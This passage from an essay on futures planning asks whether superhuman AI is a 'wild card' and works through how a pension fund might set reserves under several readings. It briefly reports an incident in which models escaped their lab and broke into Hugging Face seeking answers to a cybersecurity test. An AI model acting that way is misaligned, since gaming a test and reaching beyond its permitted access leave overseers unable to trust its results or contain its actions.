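Petersen says that wild cards generally surprise everyone, but after the letter and the talks between governments, the arrival of superhuman AI could no longer do so. Hines doubts that any event would pass that test, taken literally. He writes that even the attacks of September 11 might fail, because the US government had considered the possibility of such an attack and there had been weak signals. He therefore proposes suddenness as the real test. People may know that an event is possible and still be unprepared when it happens. A hard takeoff would be sudden enough to pass this test, but a soft one would not.

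One reader told Hines that a wild card stops being one as soon as somebody identifies it and assesses its probability, because it is then a risk to monitor. This is too strict, since it would rule out every wild card that futurists have listed. Steinmüller agrees that the surprise often fades on closer analysis, but he sees this as a benefit because people who have discussed an event in advance can respond to it more flexibly.

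People who expect rapid progress can also be surprised by the details. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Novelists had long imagined an AI that escapes from its laboratory, but few would have guessed the motive for the July break-in. According to OpenAI, whose account The Decoder summarises, the models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers.

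The consequences of the singularity can therefore be wild cards even if its arrival is not. Suppose a planner gives the arrival a 50% chance by 2045 and lists ten consequences, each with an independent 5% chance if the singularity arrives. Each consequence then has an overall chance of 2.5%, which most futurists would call low, but the chance that at least one occurs is 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 20%. The list also leaves out consequences nobody has thought of, which would be black swans in Taleb's sense.

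### What a planner would do under each reading

The reader who objected to Hines's use of the term also suggested that planners should insure against events of low probability and high impact, monitor those of medium probability and plan for those of high probability. Under this rule, the label affects how the pension fund spends its money and time.

| Reading | What the fund does | Main weakness |
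|---|---|---|
| A wild card in every respect | Tests its plan against the singularity once and buys cheap protection | Too little protection if the chance is really 20% |
| A trend to monitor | Tracks wages and AI research, and adjusts its rules each year | A hard takeoff gives little or no warning |
| A known uncertainty | States in every scenario whether and when it happens | Nobody can describe the later years in detail |
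| A wild card in timing and outcome only | Keeps reserves and emergency powers ready at all times | It pays for them every year, even if nothing happens |

Suppose the trustees want an emergency reserve equal to 10% of the fund's assets. If they regard the singularity as a trend, they might add one percentage point a year. If an 18-month transition then began immediately, they would have only 1.5% of assets in reserve when it ended. If they think the singularity could come at any time, they would set aside the whole 10% now. If the reserve earns three percentage points less than shares, it costs the fund 0.3% of its assets a year, or almost 9% over 30 years. That is a high price for protection against an event that may never happen or may make money irrelevant.

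For a plan that runs to 2050, it makes most sense to treat the singularity's arrival as a known uncertainty and only its timing and outcome as wild cards. Planners can write scenarios with and without superhuman AI, then test each one against an arrival ten years earlier than expected or a result that nobody intended. A shop with a three-year lease can reasonably treat the whole event as a wild card, unless its owner accepts the shortest forecasts. Monitoring alone is enough only for someone confident of a soft takeoff.

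Evidence from the laboratories could change these choices. If companies published monthly scores for their internal models on Epoch's index, and the scores kept rising at the recent pace of a point or two a month, planners could rely more on monitoring. A jump of 20 points after a single training run would make a hard takeoff much more plausible. The best evidence that development can be controlled would be a joint slowdown by competing laboratories that outsiders could verify. If one succeeded, the date of the singularity would depend partly on negotiation, and planners would have to follow the talks as closely as the technology. The outcome of a singularity is harder to establish in advance, because it depends on what the machines would try to do and on who, if anyone, could direct them.
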